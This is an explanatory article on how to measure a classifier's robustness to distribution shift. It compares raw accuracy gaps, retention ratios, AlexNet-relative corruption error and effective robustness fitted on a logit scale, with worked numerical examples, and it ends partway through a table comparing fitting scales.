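# Measuring robustness to distribution shift against a baseline

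## Why accuracy on shifted data is not yet a measure of robustness

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the name of the object they show, and then assigns labels to new examples. To test it, developers keep part of the labelled data out of training and measure how often the model labels that part correctly. The result is a good guide to future performance as long as future data come from the same source as the training data (statistically, the same probability distribution). Often they don't, for example because a hospital has changed how it stains tissue samples, or a city has put up buildings that older satellite images don't show. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is tested or used on. A model is robust, loosely speaking, if such a shift does little harm to its performance.

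Measuring how accuracy changes under distribution shift requires two test sets. The in-distribution (ID) test set contains held-out data from the same source as the training data. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test set contains data from a different source or data collected under different conditions. The raw gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy.

OOD test sets come in two broad kinds. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. The standard synthetic example is ImageNet-C. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) describes it as applying common corruptions, such as blur and noise, to the test images of ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes.

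Natural shifts are more varied:

- **New photographs.** Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by going back to the photo site Flickr and repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points.
- **New hospitals.** Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, trained models to spot tumours in tissue images. The models scored 93.2% on held-out images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from another hospital.
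- **New years.** The same benchmark has a land-use task in which models learn from satellite images taken before 2013 and face images from 2016 onwards. Accuracy in the worst-performing world region was 32.3%, against 48.6% when the training data included some of the later images.

With synthetic shifts, the experimenter knows exactly what changed, but they are a poor substitute for natural ones. Among the models Taori and colleagues tested, extra robustness to image corruptions correlated only weakly (r = 0.24) with extra robustness on ImageNetV2.

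### Two models, two rankings

A model can have higher OOD accuracy than another even though it loses more accuracy under the shift. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the ID test set and 75% on the OOD test set, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but B loses 14 points between the two test sets and A loses only 5. Taori and colleagues would like to call A the more robust model.

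OOD accuracy mostly tracks how good a model is in general. Recht and colleagues found that, over models ranging from 21% to 83% on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNetV2 is close to 1.11 times the ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2 points. Each extra point on ImageNet therefore comes with about 1.1 extra points on ImageNetV2, with no special effort towards robustness. If a new training method adds 3 points on ImageNet and 3.3 on ImageNetV2, it has produced a better classifier but no evidence about robustness. Taori and colleagues found that in many cases better ID accuracy explained the improvement that earlier work had credited to robustness, and that changes of model architecture in particular added little beyond what ID accuracy explained.

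This is why they say standard accuracy "acts as a confounder". In epidemiology, a confounder is a third factor that drives both the supposed cause and the effect, as when coffee drinkers have more lung cancer because more of them smoke. The word fits a little loosely here, because the training method raises the model's general skill, which raises both ID and OOD accuracy, whereas ID accuracy does not lead anyone to adopt the method. But the practical problem is the same. When two models differ in ID accuracy, comparing their OOD accuracies mixes a difference in skill with a difference in robustness, and that comparison alone cannot separate the two.

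The raw gap looks like the cure, because it takes ID accuracy into account. It is also the usual choice: *ConceptScope* (2025), a work on diagnosing bias in image datasets, describes the drop on shifted test sets as the typical way to evaluate robustness. But the gap depends on ID accuracy too. Here are four of the models that Recht and colleagues tested, from a method that predates neural networks' success on ImageNet to one of the best of 2018:

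| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Raw gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

A classifier that gets almost two thirds of ImageNet wrong has about the same raw accuracy gap as ResNet-152, or even a slightly smaller one, but few people would call the two equally robust.

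A small model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration (they are careful not to call it the true explanation) shows how such a pattern can arise. Each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Each classifier j has a single skill level s_j. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the classifier's accuracy on the test set comes out as

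accuracy = Φ((s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

We can make the shifted test set harder by raising μ until the quantity inside Φ falls by 0.3 for every classifier. Classifiers that start at 35%, 55%, 85% and 95% accuracy then lose about 10, 12, 8 and 4 percentage points. The largest raw gap is three times the smallest, even though the classifiers differ only in skill by construction. The drop is smaller near 100% accuracy because few images are borderline, and it is smaller for very weak models because they have few correct answers to lose.

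*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) shows the second of these effects in programs that predict where road users will move next, and warns that "a weak predictor can degrade little simply because it had little to lose". One of its shifts takes scenes crowded with irrelevant road users and masks those road users out. This raised the main error measure by 11% for a naive predictor, which sees neither the map nor other traffic, and by 20 to 23% for four learned models. The naive predictor was still much less accurate after the shift, with an error of 13.4 against 3.5 to 6.0 for the learned models.

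So neither ranking establishes whether A or B is more robust. A's loss of 5 points may be unusual or ordinary, depending on what models with 80% ID accuracy usually score on that test set.

### What else moves an OOD score

Accuracy on shifted data depends on the model's general skill, but also on several other factors that come from the test set or from how it relates to the training data.

Accuracy may fall on shifted data simply because the examples are harder. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled Flickr images, varying only how consistently crowd workers had to agree that an image showed its class. Average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points relative to the original ImageNet test set. The 11.8-point drop was on the version now generally used as ImageNetV2, which was meant to match ImageNet in difficulty. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues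 (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the match failed for a statistical reason. About ten workers judged each image, so each agreement rate was a noisy estimate. The Flickr pool contained more doubtful images than ImageNet did, so a high measured rate was more likely to be due to chance for a Flickr image. When they asked 40 workers about each image, average agreement was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After correcting for this bias, they estimate that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remain unexplained.

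It is debatable how far harder images excuse a drop in accuracy. Taori and colleagues point to an experiment in which people classified both test sets about equally well, and infer that an ideal classifier should show no substantial gap either. On that view, a robustness test should include images that are harder only for machines. But the lower agreement among crowd workers suggests that the new images are somewhat less clear to people as well, although agreeing that a picture shows a throne is easier than picking "throne" out of 1,000 classes. Other cases are clearer. Wheat heads are harder to detect where farmers plant more densely, as Koh and colleagues note, and a model could do worse in such a region even if all its training images came from there. They also studied records of New York police stops, using models to predict whether a pedestrian had a weapon. Performance differed widely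 between racial groups and locations, and training specifically on the groups or locations where the models did worst did not narrow the differences. Koh and colleagues suspect that the data for those groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. If so, a shift between training and test data did not cause the differences.

Labels can also be wrong, or right but incomplete. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimate that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's commonly used test set are errors, and at least 3.3% on average over ten popular test sets. If the error rate differs between the ID and OOD sets, the difference can change the measured accuracy gap. Labels can be incomplete because a photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, while the standard score accepts only one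 of them. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, count more than one valid label in about 48% of ImageNetV2 images and 16% of ImageNet images. Accepting any valid label shrank the accuracy drop for their 315 models from 6–14 points to 0–11, and to less than one point for 78 of them. However, the two test sets were labelled in separate efforts, and an earlier hand count of 1,000 images from each put the shares much closer together, at 34.4% and 30.0%. More generous labelling of ImageNetV2 could therefore account for part of the shrinkage.

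A test set is out-of-distribution only relative to a model's training data, and web-scale training sets cover a wide range of images. CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, does very well on drawings and sketches of ImageNet objects, and many took this as a sign of robustness. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) found that drawings, paintings and similar images make up at least 7.9% of a large web dataset used to train such models, or some 16 million images, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. It also found that CLIP did noticeably worse on drawings and sketches when trained only on natural photographs.

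The group's earlier *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that CLIP's performance fell little when the training images most similar to the test sets were removed. This need not contradict the later finding, because the pruning removed near-copies of test images and left millions of other drawings in place. CLIP apparently does not need to have seen a particular sketch of a dog to recognize it, but it benefits a good deal from having seen other sketches.

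Finally, the classes may occur in different proportions. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) defines label distribution shift as a change in how common each class is while the inputs within each class stay the same. For example, a model that recognises deer 95% of the time and foxes 60% of the time would score 91.5% at a site with nine deer for every fox, but 77.5% at a site with equal numbers. Accuracy would be 14 points lower at the second site even if the deer and foxes looked the same at both. Koh and colleagues list animal frequencies among the things that vary between real wildlife cameras, alongside lighting, angle and background.

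### Four things to subtract

Researchers try to remove these influences by comparing a model's OOD score with a baseline. The baseline can be the model's own ID score, which gives the raw gap. It can be the score of a simple or fixed reference model on the same shifted data, so a hard test set lowers both scores. It can be the OOD score expected of a model with this ID accuracy, based on the results of many other models. The difference between the actual and expected scores is called effective robustness. Or it can be the best score that any model of a stated kind could achieve on the shifted data, and the shortfall, measured in expected loss, is the excess risk.

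### When to subtract nothing

For some purposes, plain OOD accuracy is a better measure than any adjusted version of it. The clearest case is choosing a model to deploy on a known population. Suppose a hospital is choosing between models A and B, and the OOD test set is a fair sample of its own patients. It should pick B, which will make about ten fewer mistakes per thousand cases. A's smaller drop in accuracy only reflects how it performs on other hospitals' patients. B is also the better choice for any mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases, because it is more accurate on both test sets.

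This assumes that the one-point lead is real. Recht and colleagues note that with 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval extends up to one percentage point in either direction. It also assumes that the labels are right. Northcutt and colleagues found that high-capacity models reproduce systematic labelling mistakes more faithfully than small ones do, and so get credit for wrong answers. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the small ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled examples rose by 6%. A baseline would not help with either problem, since they require a larger or cleaner test set.

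The same reasoning applies to other practical questions. A buyer who requires 95% accuracy on next year's satellite images needs to know whether a model will reach it, and a clinic deciding how many staff should double-check a model's output needs the expected number of errors. A competition to build the best system for shifted data can rank its entries on shifted data alone. Koh and colleagues run their benchmark more or less this way. They choose and score models by OOD performance, and they welcome methods that improve it only by improving ID performance. They still ask developers to report both ID and OOD performance, so that readers can judge how much of a gain comes from a generally better model and how much from a smaller effect of the shift.

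## Choosing what to subtract: gaps, ratios and reference models

The simplest baselines use a single reference score, either the model's own score on unshifted data or the score of one other model. Both are easy to compute, but they measure different things and can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Comparing a model with itself

The raw gap (ID accuracy − OOD accuracy) amounts to a count of extra mistakes, since a gap of 12 points means 12 more errors in every hundred cases. Dividing instead of subtracting gives the share of its accuracy that the model retains:

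retention = OOD accuracy / ID accuracy

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), which tests programs that locate objects in images, calls this ratio relative performance under corruption. The benchmark ranks detectors by their average performance on corrupted images and also reports the ratio, so that readers can tell whether a detector ranks high because it is better overall or because it loses less performance under corruption. *Robo3D* (2023) uses the same ratio for 3D perception systems and calls it the resilience rate.

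A ratio of error rates can rank models differently from a ratio of accuracies. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 98% to 94% and another's from 70% to 60%. The first keeps 96% of its accuracy and the second keeps 86%. But the first model's error rate triples, from 2% to 6%, while the second's rises by only a third, from 30% to 40%. Published scores use both versions, sometimes under the same name. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026), which studies programs that estimate hard-to-measure quantities from sensor readings, also reports a relative performance under corruption, but it divides error by error, so a higher value is worse.

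### Comparing a model's losses with AlexNet's

Neither the gap nor the ratio takes account of how damaging a shift is. Losing 15 points to thick fog may be respectable, and losing 15 points to a slight change in brightness is not. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the work that introduced ImageNet-C, deal with this by using AlexNet, an early neural network for images, as a common reference. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption, each at five severities. With E for a model's error rate, s for severity and c for the type of corruption, the corruption error is

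CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c)

This measures how many mistakes a model makes on corrupted images for each one that AlexNet makes. It says nothing about how many of those mistakes the model would have made anyway, so Hendrycks and Dietterich add a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s,c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

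The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. The clean error has to be subtracted at every severity. The original formula lacks the brackets that make this clear, but *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) adds them, and the published scores fit that reading.

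Here are the three measures for two invented models, C and D, on two corruptions. The reference values are real and come from AlexNet. Averaged over the five severities, it loses 45.1 points to Gaussian noise and 13.0 to changes in brightness.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images (%) | 80 | 60 |
| Accuracy with noise (%) | 44 | 38 |
| Accuracy with changed brightness (%) | 76 | 48 |
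| Average accuracy on corrupted images (%) | 60 | 43 |
| Raw gap (points) | 20 | **17** |
| Retention (%) | **75** | 72 |
| Relative corruption error | **55** | 71 |

D has the smaller gap, but C retains a larger fraction of its accuracy because it started with more. C also has the lower relative corruption error, for a different reason. This metric divides a model's losses by AlexNet's losses on the same corruption, so a point lost to brightness counts about three and a half times as much as a point lost to noise. D loses 12 points to brightness, where AlexNet loses only 13, while most of C's losses come from noise, where AlexNet also loses many points.

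The result depends on AlexNet in particular. If the reference model lost equally many points to noise and to brightness, D would come out ahead. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" for adjusting the difficulty of corruptions, and that is true, but the ranking may change with the baseline. *Robo3D* uses two 3D perception models, CenterPoint and MinkUNet, in AlexNet's place, so its corruption errors are not on the same scale as those for ImageNet-C. (With a single corruption the reference makes no difference to the ranking. Every model's rise in error has the same denominator, and the order is that of the raw gaps.)

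The three measures also lead to different conclusions about real models. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50 has a much lower plain corruption error than AlexNet, 76.7 against 100, but a slightly higher relative corruption error, 105.0 against 100. They concluded that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed" from AlexNet to ResNet. Their figures imply that accuracy falls from 56.5% on clean images to about 21% on corrupted ones for AlexNet, and from 76.1% to about 39% for ResNet-50. The raw gaps are similar, at 35 and 37 points, but AlexNet retains 37% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 retains 51%, which looks like considerable progress. The conclusion that little had changed therefore depends on subtracting clean performance instead of dividing by it, and the data don't show which is right.

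The relative corruption error is easier to trust when two models have nearly the same clean accuracy. ResNeXt-50 has a clean error of 22.9% against ResNet-50's 23.9%, and its relative mCE is 88.6 against 105.0. The one-point difference in clean error can hardly explain that gap. The problem remains when models differ widely in clean accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on images that change gradually, for example towards heavier snow or a more cartoon-like style. It still uses the relative corruption error as its summary score, and notes that larger models do better on the benchmark partly because their ID accuracy is higher.

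### Models with little to lose

Like the raw gap, every measure that compares a model with itself can make poor models look robust, because they have little accuracy to lose. For example, Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained 21 image models to tell male from female students in American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. They trained the models only on photographs up to a given year, then tested them on later ones. The two classes are about equally common, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. Averaged over the cut-off years, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 62.3% for MLP-S, a small and basic neural network that ignores the layout of the image, and from 92.7% to 79.0% for CNN-L, a large convolutional network.

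MLP-S had the smallest drop of all 21 models, 7.1 points against CNN-L's 13.7, and Holzinger and Colletti call it the steadiest. Its retention was also higher, at 90% against 85%. Yet CNN-L had the highest average accuracy on later years of all the models. Among models trained on photographs up to 1944, MLP-S again lost the least but had the lowest accuracy on later photographs, at 57.9%. Holzinger and Colletti advise against choosing an architecture on ID accuracy alone, because the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust later. That is a reasonable warning about how fast accuracy decays, but choosing MLP-S because of it would lead to nearly twice as many errors as choosing CNN-L.

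MLP-S has the smaller gap partly because it starts only 19.4 points above chance, while CNN-L starts 42.7 points above. If the photographs changed so much that both models could only guess, MLP-S's gap would still be more than 23 points smaller. A model can score below chance if it relies on a cue that points to the wrong answer in the new data, and 18 of the 21 models trained only on photographs from 1905 scored below 50% on later years. But a model that has merely stopped being useful ends up near chance, so a weak model has less accuracy to lose.

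The same thing happens with error measures, which have no chance level. Brandt and colleagues tested models that estimate heart rate from wearable sensors, and simulated faults such as drift, noise and a stuck signal. ModernTCN's typical error rose from 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute, the largest relative increase among nine models. PatchTSMixer had the smallest, from 9.3 to 10.3. ModernTCN therefore ranks as the least robust by relative increase, even though its error with faulty sensors was still about half of PatchTSMixer's.

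They also compare each model with a naive predictor that always answers with the average of the training data. On this measure ModernTCN is the best of the nine on heart rate, with 23% of the naive predictor's error, and PatchTSMixer has 45%. The scores are linked by a simple identity:

error under faults / own clean error = (error under faults / naive error) × (naive error / own clean error)

The last factor is the model's lead over the naive predictor on clean data. A good model is therefore at a disadvantage when its error under shift is compared with its own clean error. A large relative loss can still be harmful. On a tyre-temperature task, ModernTCN again had the lowest clean error, but with faulty sensors its error was on average 38% higher than the naive predictor's.

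Weak models can also have large drops. *INCONVENIENT* (2026) trained models on convenience samples, which are easy to collect but not representative, and measured R², the share of variation that a model's predictions explain. Ridge regression (a simple linear method) and a basic neural network had the lowest ID scores, 0.524 and 0.472. They also had some of the largest drops, and ended below 0.10. R² is zero for a model that always predicts the average and can go well below zero, so a weak model can drop further on R² than on accuracy. These two models did poorly on both ID score and gap, but a small gap in a weak model is still a reason for suspicion.

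### What correcting for chance repairs

An obvious remedy is to count only performance above guessing. *None of the Others* (2025), which tests language models on multiple-choice exams, uses Cohen's kappa for this. With M answer choices,

kappa = (accuracy − 1/M) / (1 − 1/M)

Kappa is zero for guessing and one for a perfect result. The work needed this measure because some of its exams offer three choices and others four, so the same accuracy reflects different amounts of knowledge. Answering half the questions correctly gives a kappa of 0.25 with three choices and 0.33 with four.

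When robustness is measured by retention, correcting for chance reverses the result for the high-school portraits. MLP-S keeps 12.3 of its 19.4 points above chance, or 63%, and CNN-L keeps 29.0 of 42.7, or 68%. The uncorrected ratio greatly inflated MLP-S's retention by counting the 50 points that a coin toss would earn.

When both test sets have the same chance level, correcting for chance multiplies every model's gap by the same number, so it does not change which model has the smaller gap. On the portraits that number is two, so the gaps become 14.2 and 27.4 and MLP-S stays ahead. The correction also has almost no effect on tests with many classes. Guessing scores 0.1% on ImageNet, so the small gap of Fisher vectors, which get almost two thirds of ImageNet wrong, barely changes.

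Corrected retention is also unstable for models close to chance. A model that goes from 52% to 51% on a two-class task has lost half of its advantage over guessing, but a one-point sampling error could change that result to no loss or a total loss.

Finally, 1/M is the right chance level only for random guessing. When some classes are more common than others, always giving the most common answer does better. The wildlife model recognises 95% of deer and 60% of foxes. Where there are nine deer for every fox, it scores 91.5%, and always answering "deer" would score 90%. Where the animals are equally common, it scores 77.5%, and the constant answer would score 50%. If the constant answer's score is used as the chance level instead of 1/M, the model's corrected score rises from 0.15 to 0.55 between the first setting and the second, even though its accuracy falls by 14 points and it recognises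 each animal exactly as well as before. When class proportions change, a separate accuracy is needed for each class, and correcting for a single chance level is no substitute.

Even where the correction works well, it only moves the zero point. It doesn't establish how much a model of a given skill normally loses, so a corrected score can't show whether CNN-L's loss was unusually large for a model that starts at 92.7%.

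### One formula with two references

Navarro and colleagues make the choice of reference explicit in ControlledShifts, their benchmark for predicting where road users will move. Each of its three shifts divides a set of driving scenes into a seen part, for training and validation, and an unseen part, for testing. For each error measure, they divide the reference's error by the model's error on both parts:

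ratio = error of the reference / error of the model

They then take the geometric mean of the two ratios and average over the error measures:

score = average of √(seen ratio × unseen ratio)

A score above 1 means the model does better than the reference. For "quality", the reference is a naive predictor that uses only the target vehicle's past path. For "stability", it is the same type of model trained and tested on a uniform, unshifted split of the data.

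Wayformer, one of the four larger models in the study, shows how the calculation works. On the BackgroundAgents shift, which masks irrelevant road users out of crowded scenes, its final-position error is 2.43 metres on the seen part and 2.94 on the unseen part. The naive predictor's errors are 11.36 and 12.76 metres. The ratios are 4.7 and 4.3, and their geometric mean is 4.5. On the uniform split, Wayformer's own errors were 2.31 and 2.33 metres, which gives ratios of 0.95 and 0.79 and a mean of 0.87. Averaging over all five error measures gives these scores:

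| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 3.103 | 0.917 |
| MTR | 2.512 | 0.991 |
| AutoBot | 2.463 | 0.824 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.852 | 0.915 |
| Naive predictor | 1.000 | 0.954 |

The naive predictor ranks last on quality and second on stability. On the unified score, which averages each column over the three shifts, it is still last on quality but first on stability, with 1.034. Navarro and colleagues note that the two rankings nearly reverse each other, and that the formula doesn't require this, since one model could rank first on both.

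The naive predictor's high stability rank on BackgroundAgents depends, however, on one of the five error measures, which is how often a predicted path collides with another road user. Collisions became rarer after the masking, probably because fewer road users were left to hit, and this raised the stability scores of most models. Without the collision rate, the naive predictor drops from second place to last with a score of about 0.85, although three of the learned models are within 0.01 of it. MTR stays first with 0.93. Averaging several measures can therefore hide that a shift makes one of them easier to do well on.

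Difficulty also affects the stability score because the reference result comes from different scenes. On the shift that holds out unusual road layouts, the naive predictor has a stability of 1.194, which would suggest that the shift improved it. Its final-position errors there were about 8 metres, compared with more than 10 on the uniform split. The held-out roads are mostly long straight corridors, so the task was probably easier, at least on that part. The quality score avoids this problem because it compares both models on the same scenes. On BackgroundAgents, for example, the naive predictor's error rose by about 12% even though it takes no input from the road users that the masking removes, so the increase must come from the scenes themselves.

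Koh and colleagues describe training a second copy of a model on data from the shifted source and testing both copies on the same shifted test set, which holds difficulty fixed. This takes a lot of labelled data, so they don't do it for any dataset in WILDS. Where feasible, they train the second copy on a mixture of original and shifted data instead, as in the satellite-image comparison of 32.3% with 48.6%. For camera traps and code repositories, they settle for the ordinary ID test set. They expect the training and test parts of those datasets to be about equally hard, because each dataset contains many locations or repositories, divided at random between the two.

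Navarro and colleagues note that a constant-velocity model would be a principled reference but would predict so poorly that score differences between good models would not be very informative. They use a learned model instead, which predicts better but is harder to interpret. Brandt and colleagues chose the training-set average because its error is the same for every sensor fault, so severe faults still look severe in the scores. A developer who wants to know which faults are dangerous needs a constant reference like this. Dividing by AlexNet's errors deliberately evens out differences in severity, so a developer who wants no single corruption to dominate an average needs something like AlexNet.

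### Matching the baseline to the question

Effective robustness and excess risk, also listed in the table below, require more than one extra score. Relative robustness, as Taori and colleagues define it, needs only the same model without a particular training change for comparison, but it measures the effect of that change rather than the shift.

| Question | Baseline | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
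| How accurate is the model on the new data? | None | Labelled shifted test set |
| How many more mistakes per hundred cases does it make there? | Its own ID accuracy, subtracted (raw gap) | ID and shifted test sets |
| What share of its performance does it keep? | Its own ID accuracy, as a divisor, preferably after correction for chance | The same, plus the chance level of each test set |
| Does it lose more than a standard model, over corruptions of unequal difficulty? | The standard model's rise in error (relative corruption error) | Clean and corrupted results for both models, at every severity |
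| Is it better than a trivial method on the new data? | A naive predictor on the same test set | Shifted test set and the naive predictor's results |
| How much accuracy does the shift cost, at equal test difficulty? | The same type of model, trained partly on shifted data | Labelled shifted data for training as well as testing, and a second training run |
| Is it more accurate than its ID accuracy would suggest? | The trend across reference models (effective robustness) | ID and shifted results for many models |
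| Did a training change help on the new data? | The same model without the change (relative robustness) | Shifted test set and both versions of the model |
| How far is it from the best achievable result? | The lowest expected loss in a stated class of models (excess risk) | Enough labelled shifted data to estimate that loss |

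## Fitting the expected accuracy and computing effective robustness

Taori and colleagues proposed a way to find out whether model A's loss of 5 points is small for a model with 80% ID accuracy. They take a set of reference models, fit the trend that links their ID and OOD accuracies, and read off the OOD accuracy to expect from a model like A. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model exceeds that expectation:

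ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Here f is the model and β is the baseline function, which maps ID accuracy to expected OOD accuracy. A score of +3 means the model gets three more correct answers per hundred shifted examples than the baseline predicts. The score also equals the expected raw gap minus the actual raw gap, so a model scores +7 if it loses 5 points when the baseline predicts a loss of 12.

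Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the usual baseline function as

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) reverses the logit. The slope w and the intercept b come from the reference models.

### The procedure

1. Collect reference models that range from poor to very good, and measure each one's accuracy on the ID and the OOD test set.
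2. Restrict both test sets to the classes they share.
3. Convert every accuracy to its logit.
4. Fit a straight line by least squares, with the ID logit as the predictor and the OOD logit as the outcome.
5. Put the ID accuracy of the model under test through the line, and convert the result back to an accuracy with expit.
6. Subtract this expected accuracy from the model's actual OOD accuracy.

Step 4 is ordinary linear regression. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the ID and OOD logits of reference model i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

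w = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

b = ȳ − w·x̄

Any statistics package can do this linear regression. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) used the `linregress` function from the Python library SciPy in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*.

A model with an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100% can't be included in the fit because its logit is infinite. Models near these extremes also have a strong influence on the fitted line, since one percentage point near 5% or 95% changes the logit about five times as much as one point near 50%. Shi and colleagues discard models that score below 5% on ImageNet.

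### A worked example

Suppose the fit gives w = 0.9 and b = −0.5. These values are invented, but they are close to those for a real pair of test sets.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy (%) | 80 | 90 |
| Logit of ID accuracy | 1.386 | 2.197 |
| After multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.5 | 0.748 | 1.478 |
| Expected OOD accuracy (%) | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Actual OOD accuracy (%) | 75 | 76 |
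| Effective robustness (points) | **+7.1** | **−5.4** |

On this line, a model with 80% accuracy normally loses about 12 points, and one with 90% accuracy loses about 9. Model A loses far less than expected, and model B loses considerably more.

The two parameters are easier to interpret in terms of odds, because the logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. At 80% accuracy the odds are 4 to 1. The line raises them to the power w = 0.9, which gives 3.48, and multiplies the result by e^b = e^(−0.5), or 0.61, which gives 2.11 to 1, or 67.9% accuracy. A model that gets half the ID examples right has odds of 1, which w leaves unchanged, so b alone determines its OOD accuracy, here 37.8%. If w were 1, the shift would cut every model's odds by the same factor, but because w is below 1, it cuts the odds of more accurate models by a larger factor.

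For the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, Andreassen and colleagues obtained w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896, using the accuracies that Recht and colleagues had published. Applying this line to four of those models helps with an earlier puzzle, which was that a very weak classifier had about the same raw gap as ResNet-152:

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Expected (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
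|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 25.8 | −1.7 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 43.8 | +0.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | +0.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 72.4 | −0.2 |

The line predicts a loss of 9.3 points for a classifier as weak as Fisher vectors, but Fisher vectors lost 11.0. The three neural networks are all within 0.3 points of their expected accuracy, even though their ImageNet accuracies span 26 points.

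Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, though. Taori and colleagues list AlexNet at −0.28 and PNASNet at +0.21, both opposite in sign to the values in the table. They fitted their line to a different set of models and used a copy of ImageNetV2 with image compression settings closer to ImageNet's.

A line is also valid only for the pair of test sets that produced it. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted one to the average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet, some of them much harder than ImageNetV2, and got a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49. A model with 80% on ImageNet should then average about 39% on the shifted sets. Their conventionally trained ResNet-50 has 70% and 30%, exactly as the line predicts. A version of CLIP has 68% on ImageNet and averages 60% on the shifted sets, where the line predicts 29%, so its effective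 robustness is about +31 points. After further training on ImageNet its scores are 81% and 55%, and the effective robustness falls to about +15. (CLIP originally learned from other images, so ImageNet accuracy is not really ID accuracy for it, and a score of +31 needs more interpretation than one for a model trained on ImageNet.)

### Matching the classes

Shifted test sets often cover only some of the classes in the training data. ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in varied scenes, shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Taori and colleagues therefore compare ObjectNet accuracy with accuracy on the ImageNet test images from the same 113 classes. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the shift with the effect of easier or harder classes.

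The mistake can be large. Suppose a model scores 80% on all of ImageNet but 90% on the shared classes, and the invented reference line was fitted on the shared classes only. Entering 80% instead of 90% lowers the expected OOD accuracy from 81.4% to 67.9%, which overstates the model's effective robustness by 13.5 points.

Using the same classes for every model probably matters more than which classes are used. If an analyst uses accuracy on all classes for both the reference models and the model under test, the fitted line accounts for much of the difference in difficulty. Taori and colleagues also plotted their results against accuracy on the full ImageNet test set, to show that restricting the classes had not skewed their conclusions.

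Sometimes the labels must also be converted. Two of the test sets in their study consist of video frames labeled with broad categories, each covering several ImageNet classes, so a prediction counts as correct if it is any class in the correct category. Similarly, Shi and colleagues map a subset of the ImageNet classes to the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small images, before computing accuracy, so that they can compare ImageNet models with models trained on CIFAR-10.

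### Why the fit uses a stretched scale

Accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, but a straight line fitted to it can go outside that range. For example, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to untransformed accuracies predicts a negative ImageNetV2 accuracy for any model below 18% on ImageNet. Miller, Taori and colleagues point out in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that a quantity with fixed limits can follow a straight line only over part of its range. The logit transform removes the limits because its values run from minus infinity to plus infinity.

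The probit does the same job. It is Φ⁻¹(x), the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Both scales stretch the ends of the accuracy range and leave the middle almost straight. Andreassen and colleagues compared all three options using R², the share of the variation in OOD results that the line accounts for:

| Scale | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 0.981 | 0.984 |
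| Probit | 0.996 | 0.995 |
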